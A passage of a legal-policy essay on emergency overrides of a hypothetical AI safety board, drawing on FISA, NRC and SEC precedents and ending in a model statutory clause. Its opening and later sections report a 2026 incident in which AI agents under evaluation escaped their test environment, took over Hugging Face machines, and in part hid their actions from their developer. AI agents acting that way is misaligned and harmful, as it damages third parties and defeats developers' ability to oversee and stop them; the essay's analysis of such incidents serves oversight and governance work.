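One well-documented incident tests the first premise. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents went from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to controlling several groups of them in less than 13 hours. A five-member board could hardly have gathered evidence, met and voted in that time, especially on a weekend.

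| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd behavior in its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and blocks the evaluation |
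| 21 | OpenAI publicly admits its role |
| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". By then the agents had spent a weekend inside its systems. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day, which suggests that it lost time over the weekend.

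A president who declared an emergency on July 16 would not have known which company to send an order to, and OpenAI did not know either. OpenAI found out when its investigators came across some stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and Hugging Face replied that it already had (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* puts the gap between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation at roughly ten days.

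Detecting the attack and identifying its source took most of those ten days. An emergency power does not shorten either task, but a duty to report strange behavior by agents might, if the board had staff who read the reports on weekends.

OpenAI also took time to decide. It blocked the evaluation on the day it found the link, but it did not stop all training and use of the main model until July 25, and it found and shut down one more version from the same family on July 29. Someone with legal authority could have ordered a complete stop on July 20. A board would have had five days to do so, so even in this case the president's greater speed would not have been essential.

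Most of these dates come from OpenAI. It asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the incident, but only for July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore does not cover the days when OpenAI was working out what had happened and what to shut down.

The premise could become more accurate as detection improves. If companies learn to recognize such an attack within minutes, a board's deliberations will account for a much larger share of the delay. A board that can act only at scheduled meetings would then seriously delay the response.

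### Regulators that act within hours

President Jimmy Carter accepted that committees are slow in a crisis. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down, and the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) struggled to manage the response together. The law did not let them delegate their emergency authority to one member. Carter told Congress in the White House's *Message of the President* (1980) that "the Commission as a whole cannot deal expeditiously with emergencies".

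The White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980) gave emergency power to the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rather than to the president. The chair can declare an emergency at a particular licensed facility, issue orders and direct the response without a vote. The chair must follow policies that the full commission has set beforehand, keep the other members informed as far as conditions allow, and give them a complete report when the emergency is over.

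The arrangement has had its own problems. After a tsunami wrecked reactors at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011, NRC chair Gregory Jaczko used his emergency powers although no American plant had had an accident. The other four commissioners complained about his conduct. World Nuclear News' *Jaczko probe concludes* reports that the agency's inspector general cleared him of exceeding his authority, partly because the powers had also been used after the September 11 attacks. But his colleagues had not known which authority he was acting under, since nothing required him to announce it. A report from Markey's office (2011), which defended Jaczko, cited NRC guidance that gives the chair "sole discretion" over when to declare an emergency. Placing emergency powers inside a regulator allows a faster response, but someone still has to declare when those powers take effect.

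The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can act just as quickly under section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act. In an emergency, it may "summarily" suspend its requirements or impose new ones on the markets it regulates, according to an SEC order. On September 18, 2008, three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the SEC banned short selling of financial companies' shares, effective at 12:01 the next morning. (Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price.) Such an order can last no more than 30 calendar days, including any extension (SEC 2008). The president does not have to approve the order first but can end it early.

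The Federal Reserve's power is larger. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets it lend beyond the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances", normally with the votes of at least five governors. As COVID-19 froze the market for companies' short-term debt, the Fed announced six emergency lending programs between March 17 and March 23, 2020. Since 2010 the Treasury secretary has had to approve each program, which gives the executive a veto. Secretary Steven Mnuchin used it in November 2020, when he declined to extend several programs into the new year, although the Fed wanted to keep them.

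These regulators were fast because Congress had settled in advance who could act and what they could do. The second premise therefore holds mainly for boards without an emergency procedure. A chair who can order a halt at any hour can act about as quickly as a president, and is probably better informed, because the board's inspectors report to the chair.

### The harm of delay and the harm of error

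Law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made an influential case in their 2007 book *Terror in the Balance* that courts and Congress should largely defer to the president in an emergency, accepting the executive's mistakes in exchange for speed. The post *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?* summarizes their reasons: the executive is on average more competent in security matters and can act more quickly, and when it goes wrong, judges and legislators are unlikely to make things better.

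Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), extended the argument to the 2008 financial crisis, which they found resembled the aftermath of September 11. In both, a visible event revealed a danger that few people had understood, and experts disagreed about what to do. They argued that legislators who know how little they know have "no real choice but to hand the reins to the executive". A serious AI incident would probably look similar, with members of Congress watching alarming news while specialists argued about what the model was doing.

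But their evidence from 2008 does not support bypassing a regulator. Much of the rapid action they describe came from the Federal Reserve, which they call "a legally independent agency" and count as part of the Bush administration. They compare the whole executive side of government, regulators included, with Congress and the courts. An AI board with its own inspectors would have the expertise and much of the speed that they admire. A president would need a different argument to justify overriding it, one that explains why the White House knows better than the board's specialists.

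Their account of Congress is also less bleak than their conclusion. The House rejected the Treasury's first bailout plan, and Congress passed a version with more oversight within two weeks of the proposal. Congress also did not grant the Treasury's request to rule out judicial review altogether.

Relying on averages is also a problem because presidents differ enormously in competence and honesty, usually more than the decisions of a five-member body do, and a rule of deference gives the worst president the same power as the best. The Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference* argues that it is far from clear that the executive's information and speed produce better decisions even on average. It also criticizes Posner and Vermeule for arguing so abstractly that they can dismiss any counterexample.

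*In Case of Emergency* (Holmes, 2009) starts from a case in which delay can kill. Stephen Holmes, a law professor at New York University, recalls two nurses rushing in to give his unconscious daughter a transfusion. One read the blood type aloud from the bag and the other read it from her chart. Then they swapped and did it again. They knew that every second mattered, but they took the time to follow this script because the wrong blood could also have killed her.

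Holmes argues that people confuse urgency with novelty when they object that hospitals see the same injuries every week, whereas a security crisis may be unlike anything before it. A house fire is urgent but familiar, so firefighters can follow drilled rules. A new kind of terrorism may be unfamiliar but last for decades, which leaves plenty of time to consult. He wants fixed commands such as "always wash your hands" for urgent but familiar situations, and procedures such as getting a second opinion before major surgery for unfamiliar ones that allow time to consult.

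A fast AI crisis could be both urgent and novel, the combination that Holmes's division handles least well. His partial answer is that people under pressure have the same habits even when the danger is new. They freeze, fixate on one threat and hate to admit a mistake, and good procedures compensate for these habits in any emergency. Hugging Face's response in July 2026 gives him some support. The company had never faced a swarm of autonomous agents, but it canceled stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and called in outside investigators, as any competent security team would have done against a human intruder.

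Regulators also make mistakes when they hurry. At the end of 2008 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said the costs of the short-selling ban appeared to outweigh its benefits. The 30-day limit at least kept the mistake short. Whether delay is worse than error depends heavily on what the president wants to order.

### Orders to stop and orders to continue

The difference between stopping a system and letting it run can be put as a small calculation. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm if a dangerous model runs, and *C* the cost of stopping a safe one. Stopping is the better choice when

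*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose that pausing a training run costs the developer $100 million and that a dangerous model would do $100 billion of damage (both figures are invented). Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 0.1 percent. To justify ordering the run to continue, a president would have to be about 99.9 percent sure that the board is wrong about the danger.

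If pausing would let a hostile country finish a similar model first, and that would also cost $100 billion, the threshold rises to 50 percent and the president's view becomes much easier to defend. The argument for continuing therefore depends almost entirely on the claim about the rival. That claim is likely to rest on classified intelligence, which outsiders cannot check, and a president who simply wanted the model would make the same claim.

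Whether a harm can be reversed matters as well as its size. A developer that pauses a training run loses time and money, but it can save the run's state and resume later from the same point. Inspectors can find out more during the pause. If the run continues and the model copies itself to outside computers, or a spy steals its weights, no later order can undo the copying or the theft. In July, OpenAI had legal and physical control over the models and wanted to shut them down, but it still found another version nine days after linking its agents to the attack.

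An order to stop can do harm too, particularly once people depend on a system. The export directive of June 2026 was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Anthropic's American customers. A hospital that uses a model to read scans cannot simply wait 18 days, and a small company may go bankrupt in that time. A president could also use a stop order to punish a developer who had criticized him. The harm from a wrongful stop is still easier to repair than the harm from an escaped model, but these risks are reasons to keep such orders short and let a court examine them quickly.

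The case for emergency action is therefore much stronger when the president briefly stops a system the board has not yet examined than when the president restarts one the board has halted. The board loses little from a brief stop because it can still make its own decision afterwards, but a restart may leave it nothing to decide.

### How long the bypass lasts

Declared emergencies often outlast the events that caused them. Presidents were still renewing the emergencies declared over the Iranian hostage crisis and the September 11 attacks decades later, and the border wall emergency continued despite two congressional resolutions to end it. The COVID-19 emergency lasted just over three years.

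An emergency's length alone does not prove abuse, because most long emergencies support sanctions, and a hostile government or terrorist network can remain a threat for decades. But the people who made the fourth premise plausible by promising that special powers would be temporary have usually let the president decide whether to renew them. By contrast, the SEC's short-selling ban expired on October 8, 2008, less than three weeks after it began, under a statute that barred the commission from extending it beyond 30 days.

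In *Before the Next Attack* (2006), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed that a president's emergency powers expire unless Congress renews them by increasingly large majorities. The president could act alone for a week or two. Extending the emergency would then require a simple majority in Congress for about two months, 60 percent for the next two months, then 70 percent, and 80 percent for every renewal after that. A president could therefore keep special powers for long only if even the opposition thought the danger was real.

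At the final stage of Ackerman's rule, 88 representatives or 21 senators could end the emergency by voting against it. Under present law, a minority in one house can keep an emergency going by upholding the president's veto. Ackerman's rule could let a fairly small group cut off powers the country still needed, perhaps to embarrass a president before an election. The votes might also do little to restrain a president in the first weeks, because frightened legislators tend to agree with each other. Three days after the September 11 attacks, only one member of Congress voted against authorizing the use of force.

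Ackerman was thinking mainly about the detention of terrorism suspects, who can be released when the emergency ends. But if a president needs three weeks to complete an AI training run that the board has halted, much of the work could be over before Congress first votes. The declaration and its special powers might expire promptly, but the model and any copies would still exist. For a single training run, a short bypass with permanent effects seems the most likely outcome.

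### When the president has the better case

The strongest reason to bypass a board is that it has stopped working. The Merit Systems Protection Board had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 until March 2022. An AI board without enough members could not halt anything, even if its inspectors reported alarming findings. A president could fairly act in its place, at least if he had nominated people for the empty seats. If he had dismissed the members or never tried to replace them, he would be justifying the bypass with a problem he had caused.

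A board can also be too close to the companies it supervises. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the NRC relied too heavily on licensing and paid too little attention to the safety of plants in operation. If an AI board ignored clear warnings because its members admired the developers or hoped to work for them, a president would have good grounds for ordering a temporary stop. But a president who wants a run to continue can just as easily claim that activists or a rival company have too much influence over the board. The accusation deserves more trust when the president uses it to justify caution and when the president publishes the evidence for it.

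Some tasks belong to the executive in any case. If somebody steals a model and runs it on servers abroad, the board has no license to withdraw and no inspectors to send. Only the president can order a military response or ask an ally to disconnect the machines. Agreements with other governments also fall to the president. If two countries discovered that similar models were behaving dangerously, their leaders might agree to pause training on both sides that night. An American president would then need to make domestic developers comply at once, and could lose the other country's cooperation by waiting for a hearing. This is a persuasive case for speed, and the action it requires is again an order to stop.

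The hardest case for the board is defense against an attack already under way. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, it first sent its records to leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines, and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters.

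Suppose the board had halted the only model able to protect hospitals from a similar attack. Many people would want the president to override that order and put the model back into service for a few days. The risk would be limited if the model was finished, its weaknesses were known, and the defenders could switch it off themselves. A half-trained model that has been hiding its actions from its developer meets none of these conditions.

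## How a statute could be drafted to resist an emergency override

Congress could settle many of the legal doubts about an override in advance by addressing emergencies in the board's own statute. Good drafting can take away a president's stronger legal arguments and change what a developer risks by cooperating with him. It cannot stop a president who is willing to break the law, and the Constitution puts some matters beyond Congress's reach. The sample clauses, like the model board, are hypothetical.

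### An exclusivity clause

An *exclusivity clause* makes one procedure the only lawful way to do something. The board's might read:

> A halted training run may resume only as this Act provides. Nothing in the National Emergencies Act, the Defense Production Act or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act authorizes an exception. A later statute authorizes an exception only if it refers to this section.

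This wording blocks substitution. A president who used the DPA to restart a run would be acting against an express prohibition, which would put him in Jackson's third category. The last sentence matters because a president once avoided a clause that lacked it.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) usually requires the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping for foreign intelligence inside the United States. Congress made FISA and the criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance. President George W. Bush's warrantless surveillance program nevertheless bypassed that court. The Department of Justice's *Legal Authorities Supporting the Activities of the National Security Agency* (2006) defended the program in five steps:

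1. FISA banned surveillance "except as authorized by statute", without specifying that the statute had to be FISA.
2. In September 2001 Congress had authorized "all necessary and appropriate force" against those behind the attacks. Intercepting an enemy's messages is a normal part of war, so this resolution was such a statute.
3. The exclusivity clause could not prevent that, because one Congress cannot limit the powers of the next.
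4. If the statutes were ambiguous, courts should read them in the way that avoided a constitutional conflict.
5. If no such reading was possible, FISA was unconstitutional as applied to this program, because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief.

On this account Bush was in Jackson's first category. The argument from the 2001 resolution was weak. FISA already allowed surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declared war, and it is hard to believe that a resolution that didn't mention wiretapping gave the president more freedom than a declaration of war would have. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Conduct Warrantless Electronic Surveillance to Gather Foreign Intelligence Information* observed that the administration read the resolution as permitting "virtually any action reasonably calculated to prevent a terrorist attack".

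Congress fixed the wording with the *FISA Amendments Act of 2008*. Under the U.S. Code's *Statement of exclusive means*, which is still in force, "only an express statutory authorization" can add to the listed surveillance procedures. Congress also deleted the phrase "authorized by statute" from the criminal ban, according to notes in the U.S. Code, and instead named the chapters that can authorize surveillance. A president would now struggle to find a wiretapping power in a general resolution about military force.

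The argument about later Congresses could still be used against an AI board. The DPA is older than any board would be, but it expires every few years, and each renewal is a new statute. Government lawyers could present the next renewal as new permission to override a halt. Requiring a later statute to refer to the section makes that argument much harder, although a court could still find that Congress had clearly meant to change the rule without mentioning it.

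A president could claim that the commander in chief may complete a military model whatever Congress has enacted, and no statutory wording can rule that claim out. Truman's lawyers made a similar claim about steel for the Korean War and lost. Taking over a private company's training run looks more like taking over a steel mill than like intercepting an enemy's phone calls. Congress should at least avoid weakening its own case. In 1978 its negotiators conceded in their report that the exclusivity clause in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act "does not foreclose a different decision by the Supreme Court", and in 2006 the Department of Justice quoted that concession against Congress's position.

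### Emergency powers that expire

Congress could also reduce the temptation to look for another statute by supplying a fast, lawful way to act:

> The Chair may order a halt at any hour, for up to 14 days. The President may order a halt for up to 14 days, or return a finished model to service for up to 72 hours to defend against an attack in progress. A President's order then ends unless Congress extends it by law.

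The chair's power follows the arrangement at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The president's power allows him to stop systems and briefly use a finished one, but never to restart a halted training run, because a run with two weeks left would finish before Congress voted.

*Chadha* allows a statute to end the override power after fourteen days unless Congress extends it, but would not allow a clause that let the House or the Senate alone cancel the president's order, because that would change the law without the other house or the president. The expiry date needs no later vote because both houses passed it and a president signed it as part of the original act. An extension is new law, so it must pass both houses and go to the president, who would presumably sign it. The president therefore needs a majority in each house to keep using the power, as he would under the bills to reform the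 NEA.

*Chadha* also removed Congress's easiest check on the president's NEA powers but left the powers themselves in place. To prevent a repeat, the board's statute should say that if a court strikes down the time limit, the president's power ends too.

The closest precedent for a short override is FISA's 15-day window, which was meant to give Congress time to consider wartime amendments. The Department of Justice used the window to argue for more power, claiming that Congress had left the rules for a longer war open and that the 2001 resolution had then filled the gap. A statute that allows a short override therefore needs both an exclusivity clause and explicit rules for what happens when the override ends.

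The other weakness is that a president can issue the order again, as the Campbell orders showed. Congress could forbid a second order "on substantially the same facts", but a president can usually find some new facts, and a court would have to decide whether they were different enough.

### No immunity for ignoring a halt

The DPA's section 707 gives a developer a reason to follow the president instead of the board. Congress could reverse the incentive:

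> Section 707 of the Defense Production Act does not protect conduct that a halt forbids. No official's order or certification is a defense. No one is liable for refusing government work that would violate a halt.

The last sentence gives a company that obeys the board the kind of immunity that section 707 gives a company that obeys the president. A developer unwilling to follow a DPA order would no longer have to weigh the board's fines against a possible prison term for disobeying the order.

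In the most relevant precedent, Congress did the opposite. Telephone companies had helped with Bush's surveillance program, and customers sued them. The 2008 act that strengthened FISA's exclusivity clause also ended those lawsuits. *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* describes the immunity question as particularly contentious (Liu, 2008). Under the text in CustomsMobile's *Procedures for implementing statutory defenses*, a court must "promptly" dismiss a suit if the attorney general certifies that the company acted on one of several kinds of authority. For the program after September 11, the certification could rest on a written assurance that the president had approved the activity and that it was lawful. The immunity applied to cases already pending in July 2008 (U.S. Code, 2018).

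The companies reasonably argued that they could not check a secret legal opinion, and that a government facing terrorists needs businesses to help quickly. A developer that the board has ordered to halt has less excuse, because the order specifies exactly what the law forbids. But its lawyers would know that Congress has forgiven companies before, and they might advise that Congress would do so again.

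A president can also pardon executives for federal crimes, but a pardon does not block state penalties or private claims for damages. The statute would therefore be stronger if it let people harmed by the model sue the developer.

### Access rights and clearance deadlines

To close the route of exclusion, Congress would have to legislate on who may see classified work:

> Members and designated inspectors have a need to know about every run the Board licenses. Agencies shall decide their clearances within 30 days and give written reasons for any refusal. If no inspector has access by then, the developer shall pause the run.

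This relies on the exception that *Egan* left for a specific statute. Congress has legislated on clearances before, in a 2004 law, now in the U.S. Code (2019), that required the president to choose a single body to oversee investigations and decisions. The law also set a target of deciding 90 percent of applications within an average of 60 days, "to the extent practical". But it leaves the definition of a need to know to the president's executive orders.

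The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board shows how a right of access can help a watchdog expose violations. Congress created the five-member board after the September 11 attacks to check whether counterterrorism programs respect Americans' rights. Its statute gives it access to classified records and requires agencies to provide clearances quickly, though it sets no deadline. According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), the board played a major part in exposing violations under Section 702 of FISA, which allows the government to collect foreigners' communications without a warrant.

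It also shows how a president can make that right almost useless without refusing anyone a clearance. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) recounts that a White House personnel official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten on January 21, 2025, asking them to resign within two days. When they did not, President Trump dismissed them. A third Democrat also lost her seat, which left one Republican, Beth Williams, on a board that needs three members for a quorum. LeBlanc told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that without a quorum the board could not issue guidance or reports of its own.

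The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff kept issuing reports under a policy the board had adopted in October 2024, while it still had a quorum. One of these, *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (April 2026), largely praised the program. FBI searches for Americans' information had fallen from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, and the staff warned that too much hesitation could cause the bureau to miss threats. That may be right, but critics told Nextgov that the report reflected one member's views, and no other members remained to dissent.

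LeBlanc and Felten sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that Trump had removed them unlawfully, but his injunction bound other officials and not the president, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members' Dismissal Overturned* (2025). Six weeks later, three D.C. Circuit judges suspended the ruling in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). They noted that the board's statute does not expressly limit removal, and they declined to infer a limit for a body that does not decide cases, even though the board had lost its quorum.

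After the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*, even an express statutory protection against removal would probably not stop a president from firing the members of a board that can order a halt. A better response is to let the board's work continue without them. When the National Labor Relations Board lacked a quorum for nearly a year, its regional offices kept investigating some complaints and running elections (National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026)). After regaining its quorum, the board ruled that regional directors may keep using the powers it has delegated to them if it loses its quorum again (Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026)). Congress could write the same rule into the AI board's statute, so that existing halts stay in force and senior inspectors can order new ones.

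That would be useful even against a president who removed every member of the board. Blacksberg (2026), in *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*, describes how Trump did this to that bipartisan body. The remaining weakness is *Egan*. If the president's control of secrets comes from the Constitution, a court might refuse to enforce a 30-day deadline. It could more easily enforce the duty to pause, because that duty falls on the developer and does not require anyone to reveal a secret.

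### Notice and published reasons

Presidents and their officials can apply pressure quietly, so Congress could make publicity a condition of the power:

> An order affecting a halt takes effect only after the President has sent it to the Board and Congress, with the facts and legal authority on which it is based. The President shall publish the order and an unclassified statement of reasons within 48 hours. A developer that receives such an order or request shall give the Board a copy within 24 hours.

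If a statute makes an override order valid only if the president gives notice of it, an unreported order has no legal effect, and a developer that follows it cannot use it as a defense. That makes the condition more effective than the reporting duties in the National Emergencies Act, which are not enforced.

The Department of Justice argued in 2006 that officials had briefed leaders of both parties on the surveillance program more than a dozen times. But secret briefings like the ones Senator Rockefeller complained about cannot lead to a vote. The statute therefore has to require notice to at least one committee that can send legislation to the floor, with a classified annex if necessary.

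A president may also deny that Congress can regulate his paperwork. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* describes the White House's attempt to scrap the Presidential Records Act, the law on preserving presidents' official papers. The sample clause therefore also puts a duty on the developer, which has no constitutional powers to invoke. The duty covers requests as well as orders, so it would apply to a threatening phone call, but it would work only if the developer chose to report the call. Many developers would probably keep quiet if they depended on government contracts.

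### A right to sue and a quick decision

The Justice Department will not sue the president for defying the board, so somebody else has to be able to:

> Any State, and any person injured by an override, may sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court shall rule within 21 days, and the halt stays in force until it does.

Courts treat a deadline for judges as a strong request, because nothing happens to a judge who misses it. The sentence before the deadline is more important, because it removes the president's advantage from delay. Similarly, when a debtor files for bankruptcy, most creditors have to stop collecting immediately, without a judge's order.

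The privacy board's case shows how long a dispute over dismissals can last when its timing is left to the ordinary process. The appeals court put the case on hold while the Supreme Court considered *Slaughter* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). Lawyers were still arguing it at a hearing in November 2026, about 22 months after the dismissals (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The fired members argued that Congress had shown it meant to keep the board independent by moving it out of the president's executive office and deleting a clause from its statute. The outcome could affect other agencies (James, 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*).

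Congress can speed up court challenges to a statute. It sent challenges to a 1985 budget law straight to a three-judge panel, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court, and they were resolved in less than seven months. That would still be far too slow for a three-week training run unless the halt stayed in force during the litigation.

A statutory right to sue does not by itself give a plaintiff *standing*, which requires a real injury. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that six members of Congress lacked standing even though a statute expressly let members sue. Developers that object to the override and competitors that follow the rules could have standing, and so could a state if the override prevented it from enforcing its own law.

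Congress could also let private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the fine. People who report fraud against the government already do this under the False Claims Act, and the Supreme Court accepted in 2000 that they have standing because the government has assigned them part of its claim. An engineer at the developer could then bring the case without proving a personal injury. But the Justice Department can ask a judge to dismiss such suits, and three current justices have suggested the arrangement may be unconstitutional.

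### Duties beyond the president's control

A president can dismiss the board's members but not judges, state officials or members of Congress. A drafter could therefore give each of them some of the work:

> A halted run may resume only when the district court finds that the Board followed this Act. The Comptroller General shall audit every halt and report to Congress. States may enforce their own safety laws against any developer, including one performing federal work.

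A statute could require the executive to go to a judge before it acts, following the precedent of FISA. Judges have life tenure and can act quickly on a warrant. But they know little about AI and would mostly check whether the board had considered the evidence. This review would still constrain new board members who lift a halt as a favor to the president.

**A congressional agency.** The comptroller general runs the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, and serves a 15-year term. A 1985 budget law let the comptroller general calculate spending cuts that the president then had to carry out. The Supreme Court struck down this arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) because Congress can remove the comptroller general by joint resolution. The Court held that Congress may not give the power to execute a law to an official it can remove by means other than impeachment.

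It is fairly clear that an office answering to Congress may inspect, audit and publish, because Congress needs information to legislate, but may not license a training run or order one to stop. The office could still keep copies of the AI board's evidence, which would be valuable if a president replaced the board's members and the new members denied there had been any danger.

Attaching an office to Congress does not guarantee that a president won't try to remove its leader. The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress, but the Trump administration has fought in court to remove its head, Shira Perlmutter. Lidgett (2026), in *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*, reports the administration's argument that the ruling for Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve does not entitle Perlmutter to stay in office while she sues.

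**States.** State regulators answer to governors, so a president cannot dismiss them or their lawyers. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. The main weakness of relying on states is that they generally may not regulate the federal government's own work. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court overturned a fine on a contractor who had started building on an Air Force base without a state license. A DPA order might give a developer the same protection. Congress can waive that protection, but only in clear language, which is the purpose of the words "including one performing federal work".

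### The model clause

Put together, with some of the repairs, the tools make a section of about a page:

> (a) No person, including a federal agency, may resume a halted run except under this section. No emergency, defense production or economic powers statute authorizes an exception unless it refers to this section. (b) The Chair, the President or, if the Board lacks a quorum, the senior inspector may order a halt for 14 days. The President may use a finished model for defense for 72 hours. The President may not renew either power on substantially the same facts without a new law. If a court invalidates a limit on the President's power, that power ends. (c) Compliance with a halt is a complete defense to violating another order, but compliance with another order is no defense to violating a halt. (d) A classified run must pause if the Board's inspectors still have no access after 30 days.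 (e) An order has no effect until the President sends it to Congress and the Board. (f) Injured persons and States may sue, and the halt continues until the court rules. (g) The Comptroller General receives the Board's evidence. State safety laws apply to federal contractors.

The clause works quite well against a president who obeys the courts. Suppose the developer has three weeks of training left and the defense secretary orders it to continue. The order has no legal basis under (a), and under (c) it is safe for the developer to refuse but not to comply. If the developer resumes anyway, a rival or a state can sue that day. The judge does not have to decide how a 1950 supply law applies to AI, because Congress has already answered that question. The training run stays paused during the case.

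The president would still have lawful options. He could ask Congress for an exception, or replace the board's members with people who might lift the halt after giving reasons. He could also move the project into a government laboratory. The words "including a federal agency" are meant to cover such a laboratory, but his claim as commander in chief would be strongest there. A court might well accept it for a weapon the military was building itself.

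A president who doesn't obey the courts could call the clause unconstitutional, dismiss the board and tell the developer to ignore any injunction. Judges can punish disobedience as contempt, but the process is slow when the government resists. In 2025 officials flew Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador after a court told them not to (Law360's *DC Circ. Judges Clash Over Fate Of Deported Venezuelans*). A judge opened a contempt inquiry, but Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary at its center, had left office by the time the full D.C. Circuit heard arguments about the inquiry's limits. Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry* reports that the Justice Department wanted the judge to refer her for contempt and not pursue anyone else.

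The clause is more effective against the company. A judge can fine a developer every day until it obeys, and the president generally cannot pardon that kind of civil contempt. The developer's banks, insurers and foreign customers may also not want to deal with a firm that is openly violating a court order, and the next administration could collect the statutory fines. A loyal developer might accept all this if it expected the president's party to stay in power. No clause in a statute would stop troops if the president sent them to run the data center.

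### Does a strict law invite defiance?

Some people would object that the clause makes matters worse. A president who sincerely believes that a halted model could save thousands of lives will use it even if the law forbids it, much as Lincoln acted first in 1861 and asked Congress for approval afterwards. If the law forbids what the country needs, he and the public both get used to the president breaking it. The next president may then defy a court with a worse excuse. On this view, a vague statute is safer because it lets a president act in a crisis without claiming to be above the law.

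The Bush administration's defense of its surveillance program gives the objection some support. Bush argued that FISA suited "long-term monitoring" but was too slow for terrorists who kept changing their phones, and that a two-minute call could lead to thousands of deaths. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales told reporters in December 2005 that members of Congress had advised the administration that changing the law would be difficult, if not impossible.

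But FISA was not especially rigid. The attorney general could approve emergency surveillance at once and had 72 hours to apply to the court. The administration bypassed this process partly because it wanted to intercept communications without meeting the court's standard of proof. Once Congress knew about the program, it loosened the law in 2007 and again in 2008. The program's secrecy seems to have been a bigger obstacle to changing the statute than the statute's supposed inflexibility.

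This history also counts against the idea that a flexible clause prevents defiance. The 14-day and 72-hour powers would cover most cases in which a president has good reason to act, such as stopping a dangerous system or defending hospitals from an attack, but they would not satisfy a president who wanted to finish the halted run. In the rare crisis where finishing it was the right choice, he would have to persuade Congress within days or break the law openly. A quick vote is possible, since Congress authorized force three days after the September 11 attacks, but legislators would have to overrule the inspectors on evidence that few of them could judge.
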